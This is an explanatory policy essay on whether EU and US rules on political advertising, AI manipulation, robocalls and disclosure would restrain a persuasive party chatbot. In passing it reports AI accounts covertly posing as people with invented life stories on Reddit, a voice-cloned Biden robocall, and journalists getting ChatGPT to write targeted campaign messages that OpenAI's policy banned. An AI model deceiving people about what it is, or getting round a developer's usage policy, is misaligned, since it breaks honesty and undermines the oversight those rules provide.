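The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) restricts how campaigns use personal data to target online adverts. Campaigns must collect the data from the person concerned, not buy it from a broker, and must get that person's explicit consent to use it specifically for political advertising. Even with consent, they may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions, religion or health.

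The party chatbot has no profile of the voter, so it seems to comply. But a voter who types that she worries about immigration and wages gives it personal data, probably including her political opinions. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address an advert "only to a specific person or group of persons", and a reply written for one voter might fit that definition. That reading would put nearly every political chatbot at risk of breaking the rules, so a narrower one is more likely. The board of EU data protection authorities was still preparing guidelines on these rules in spring 2026, according to *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (Bressanelli and Bernardi, 2026).

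If personal data adds only about half a point to a conversation's effect, limits on targeting will not make chatbots much less persuasive. They can still make it harder to choose whom to talk to. In the Levers study, people who initially disagreed moved about 60% further than the average participant. A campaign that could find its opponents and talk only to them would therefore get more from each conversation, without changing a word of what the chatbot wrote. (Some of that gap may be drift towards the middle of the scale, and a campaign may care more about undecided voters than about opponents.)

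The preamble to the regulation also suggests that advertising services could limit campaigns to combining five categories of data. That cap would probably achieve little by itself, because in the MIT experiments with finished adverts, targeting by one trait gave the full benefit. The ban on profiling by political opinion matters more, since party affiliation was one of the most useful traits.

Besides persuasion, the preamble cites privacy, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities and the fragmentation of public debate as reasons for the limits. A party that tells pensioners one thing and students another is harder to hold to account, even if neither message works especially well. These are good reasons for the rules, but the rules will not counter AI persuasion.

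### Adverts

The EU regulation also bars most foreign sponsors from buying political advertising services in the three months before an election. The rule relies on sponsors' own declarations, so a foreign government would have to lie about its identity to hire a firm to run the party chatbot. If it ran the chatbot itself through its own accounts, the ban would not apply because it would not be buying a service.

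Google and Meta had a bigger effect on reach when they stopped carrying political adverts in the EU before the regulation took full effect. Google complained that the definition of political advertising covered too wide a range of issues to identify reliably. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, parties had spent about €9 million on more than 30,000 Facebook and Instagram adverts before the 2024 European elections. They add that political adverts still appeared during Hungary's parliamentary campaign.

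The party can no longer easily buy adverts inviting people to chat, but its opponents and campaigning charities have also lost a cheap way to answer it. Chen and colleagues estimate that, under most assumptions, a YouTube advert costs less per persuaded voter than a chatbot. Removing adverts may therefore leave persuasive chatbots with less competition, but nobody has measured the net effect.

### Calls, texts and fake accounts

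In the United States, the most relevant rules cover the channel used to send a message, deception about who or what is speaking, and fabricated recordings. They mostly do not apply to chatbots run by political parties.

| US rule | What it covers | Would it stop the party chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal robocall law: voice calls | Calls to mobile phones in an artificial voice without the person's consent | Yes, if it phones people |
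| Federal robocall law: texts | Automated texts to randomly or sequentially generated numbers | Not if it texts a list of voters |
| California's bot law | Bots that hide what they are in order to influence a vote online | No |
| Federal election law on misrepresentation | Candidates who fraudulently claim to speak for an opponent | No |
| State deepfake laws | Deceptive fabricated images, audio or video in election material | No |

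In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the 1991 robocall law. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million, although a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law, so they could reject its rule on AI voices.

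Texts fall outside the law's consent requirement because another Supreme Court decision, *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), limited the definition of an autodialler to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. A company that texts 1.1 million people from a voter file, as Convos did in Wisconsin, generally doesn't need such equipment. The law therefore requires consent for AI phone calls, which few campaigns have made so far, but not for the texts that campaigns already send.

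Mobile carriers partly fill the gap by requiring organizations that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register. A non-profit called Campaign Verify confirms the identity of political senders. These checks make impersonation harder but don't restrict a genuine party.

A cap on message volume would affect every sender equally. About 0.9% of the people who got the Wisconsin texts replied, so a limit of 100,000 texts per campaign would allow about 900 conversations instead of 10,000. It would also stop the same campaign from reminding a million supporters to vote, which is a lot to give up to prevent about 9,100 conversations.

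The best evidence that limits on messaging work comes from WhatsApp. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times, so that users could forward them to only one chat at a time. Such forwards fell by 70% by the company's own count, which doesn't show whether fewer people were persuaded. The limit slows rumours that spread from person to person, but it doesn't apply to new messages that a chatbot writes for each person.

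Account verification has to work against software that writes like a person. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as people with invented life stories. The forum's moderators found out when the researchers told them. Checking that a real person runs each account would have made this harder, but it would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents and victims of abuse.

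### The ban on harmful manipulation

The AI Act bans some AI systems for the way they influence people. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The party does.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This is doubtful for a chatbot that is open about being AI, though the guidelines point to consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead through its presentation.
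3. The techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines place "lawful persuasion" outside the ban, and Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes it as persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy.
4. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. It is hard to see what significant harm a voter suffers by changing her mind about immigration and voting for a legal party.

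The ban almost certainly doesn't cover the party chatbot. Authorities have to interpret the ban narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban could be more useful to a health agency. A chatbot that invented side effects to talk patients out of cancer treatment would fairly clearly meet all four conditions, even if its operator meant no harm. Developers also have to build in reasonable safeguards against such uses.

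### Telling people what the chatbot is for

The AI Act now requires providers to design AI systems so that users know they are dealing with an AI, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026). The party chatbot already tells users this. The evidence suggests that the rule does little to reduce persuasion. In the UK experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, an AI label made no difference, but revealing the chatbot's aim and instructions, which the Act doesn't require, halved its effect.

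The EU regulation on political advertising can help voters see the motive behind a chatbot. If a party pays a company to run the chatbot, the company must normally label it as a political advert and name the sponsor, which gives voters a good idea of the motive. If the party runs the chatbot itself, the labelling rules don't apply. According to a consultation draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), the regulation covers in-house activity only where a campaign uses targeting or similar techniques to deliver online adverts. This distinction is odd, because voters would be equally persuaded either way.

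A rule could close the gap by requiring every campaign chatbot to open with a sentence such as "I am an AI, and this party has instructed me to win your support." The party controls the first screen or text, so the notice would reach everyone who uses the chatbot. If the UK result carried over, the notice would halve the chatbot's effect. Nobody has tested a notice that short, or one that voters see every time, but it is the most promising measure against the party chatbot. None of the EU or US rules described here clearly requires it.

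The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI may eventually help. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election or how people vote, unless people never see its output, as with software that plans a campaign's logistics. The party chatbot is therefore high-risk. It may still be used for persuasion, but its provider must assess risks, keep documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. These duties start in December 2027, and a chatbot already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A party could avoid the duties by launching early and keeping its chatbot largely as it is, though the chatbot would fall behind newer models.

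### What developers can refuse or test

AI developers can prohibit uses of their models that the law allows. In January 2024, a group supporting the presidential candidate Dean Phillips released Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated him and told users it was an AI. It was almost the same as the party chatbot discussed earlier. OpenAI's rules banned the use of its models for political campaigning, and within days the company stopped the bot by suspending the account of the start-up that had built it.

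Other developers have different rules. In 2025 Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign material with narrower rules against deception, election disruption and voter targeting. Those rules would probably allow the party chatbot, so a campaign that one company turned away could try another.

Usage policies also fail to stop some banned uses. In August 2023, The Washington Post got ChatGPT to write campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters, months after OpenAI had banned this. In the persuasion experiments, commercial models readily argued for a political position when told to. Developers can train a model to refuse, as the results with GPT-5.2 and conspiracy theories suggest, but refusing to write one-sided political arguments would also deny help to students, speechwriters and ordinary citizens who want to make a case.

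Some developers test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a "medium" persuasion risk. Its safety framework at the time would have blocked the release of a model rated "high". In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from that framework, leaving the risk to be handled through usage policies and investigations of misuse. Later that year, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its own framework tracks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

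Authorities would learn from testing how persuasive new models are, but tests can miss the effect of later changes. A developer that tested only the original model would have missed the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues got from a small open model by adding a reward model. There is also no agreed level at which a model's honest persuasion is too strong for release. Capping the length and speed of replies would reduce a model's persuasiveness more predictably, since these limits erased AI's lead over expert debaters, but it would also make the model less useful to anyone who wants a full answer.

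### Finding out afterwards

An authority that can't prevent a campaign may still be able to expose it. The EU regulation requires a public archive that keeps each online political advert for seven years after it last ran and lists its sponsor, cost and any use of targeting. Journalists, researchers and rival parties can also request records from the companies involved.

The archive did not yet exist in May 2026, according to Bressanelli and Bernardi. Google had removed seven years of EU political adverts from its own archive, so researchers could see less than before the regulation. It is also unclear what the archive would hold for a chatbot. An opening text message is easy to file, but the persuasion happens in thousands of private replies. It would be more useful to require campaigns to deposit the chatbot's instructions and let outsiders hold test conversations with it. Rivals could then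 answer its arguments without anyone having to read voters' messages.

Developers can sometimes see misuse that outsiders can't. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had removed five covert influence operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. The low scores are encouraging but don't prove that removal works, because the operations may have been failing anyway. OpenAI could also count only the operations it had found. Investigators look for fake identities and coordinated accounts, so they would not look into the party chatbot, which has neither.

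### Speech, advocacy and open models

Every lawyer, charity and canvasser selects evidence. A law against one-sided but true political argument would cover most campaign leaflets as well as the party chatbot. A chatbot can argue this way with a million people at once, using more facts than any canvasser could remember, but a newspaper also reaches a million people, and few would accept a ban on partisan editorials. The chatbot is new in that voters can't see its instructions and opponents can't see its answers, which is a better argument for disclosure than for a ban.

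US courts have been more willing to uphold rules about how messages are delivered and who sponsors them than rules about their content. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election material as a violation of free speech, after a challenge by the creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris. By contrast, when political consultants challenged the robocall law in 2020, the Supreme Court removed an exception for collecting government debts but kept the ban. In *Citizens United* (2010), which allowed companies to spend freely on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld a requirement that adverts name their sponsor. A rule requiring chatbots to carry a short notice of who runs them and why would therefore probably survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on manipulation, although courts might object if operators had to publish a chatbot's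 full instructions.

The EU regulation avoids much of this difficulty because it doesn't regulate what adverts say, including whether they are true. That protects free speech, but it also means the regulation can't restrict the selective argument that the party chatbot mainly relies on.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken any measure that depends on the developer. OpenAI could suspend Dean.Bot's maker because the bot ran on OpenAI's servers, but nobody can suspend a copy of a model on a party's own computer. Releasing a model openly doesn't exempt it from the AI Act's ban on manipulation, but an authority still has to find the person using it. Open models do less to weaken limits on reach, because someone with a powerful open model still needs phone numbers, accounts or adverts to find an audience.

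### Who enforces the rules

In Ireland, the Electoral Commission, the media regulator and the Data Protection Commission share responsibility for the regulation on political advertising. Other EU countries can divide the work differently. They can also choose their own penalties, because the regulation sets a maximum fine of 6% of annual income or turnover but no minimum. Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that companies may base themselves in the countries with the lightest penalties. An election can also end before a case does, so the regulation gives larger companies only 48 hours to answer an authority's request for information in the last month of a campaign.

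The more serious problem is that officials have a stake in the outcome. In 2010 an anti-abortion group planned billboards in Ohio accusing Steve Driehaus, a congressman seeking re-election, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. Driehaus complained under a state law against false campaign statements, and the billboard company refused to put them up. He lost anyway, and courts later struck down the law, but too late for the group to run the billboards before the vote. A law against manipulative chatbots would give incumbents a similar way to block criticism, and its standard would be vaguer than falsehood.

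The EU has a milder version of this problem. One proposal is that before an election, each country would list the topics that count as political, which would make the advertising rules easier to apply. Bressanelli and Bernardi point out that governing politicians could exploit such a list. The regulation also exempts official information from governments unless it is designed to influence an election or a law. A health ministry can therefore correct a rumour without following the rules for political adverts, but someone has to decide when a minister's information counts as campaigning.

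Independent regulators help prevent favouritism, and the regulation's preamble calls for them to be free from political pressure. Simple rules help more, because an official who checks whether a chatbot named its sponsor, or how many texts a party sent, has far less room to favour anyone than one who decides whether a true argument was manipulative.
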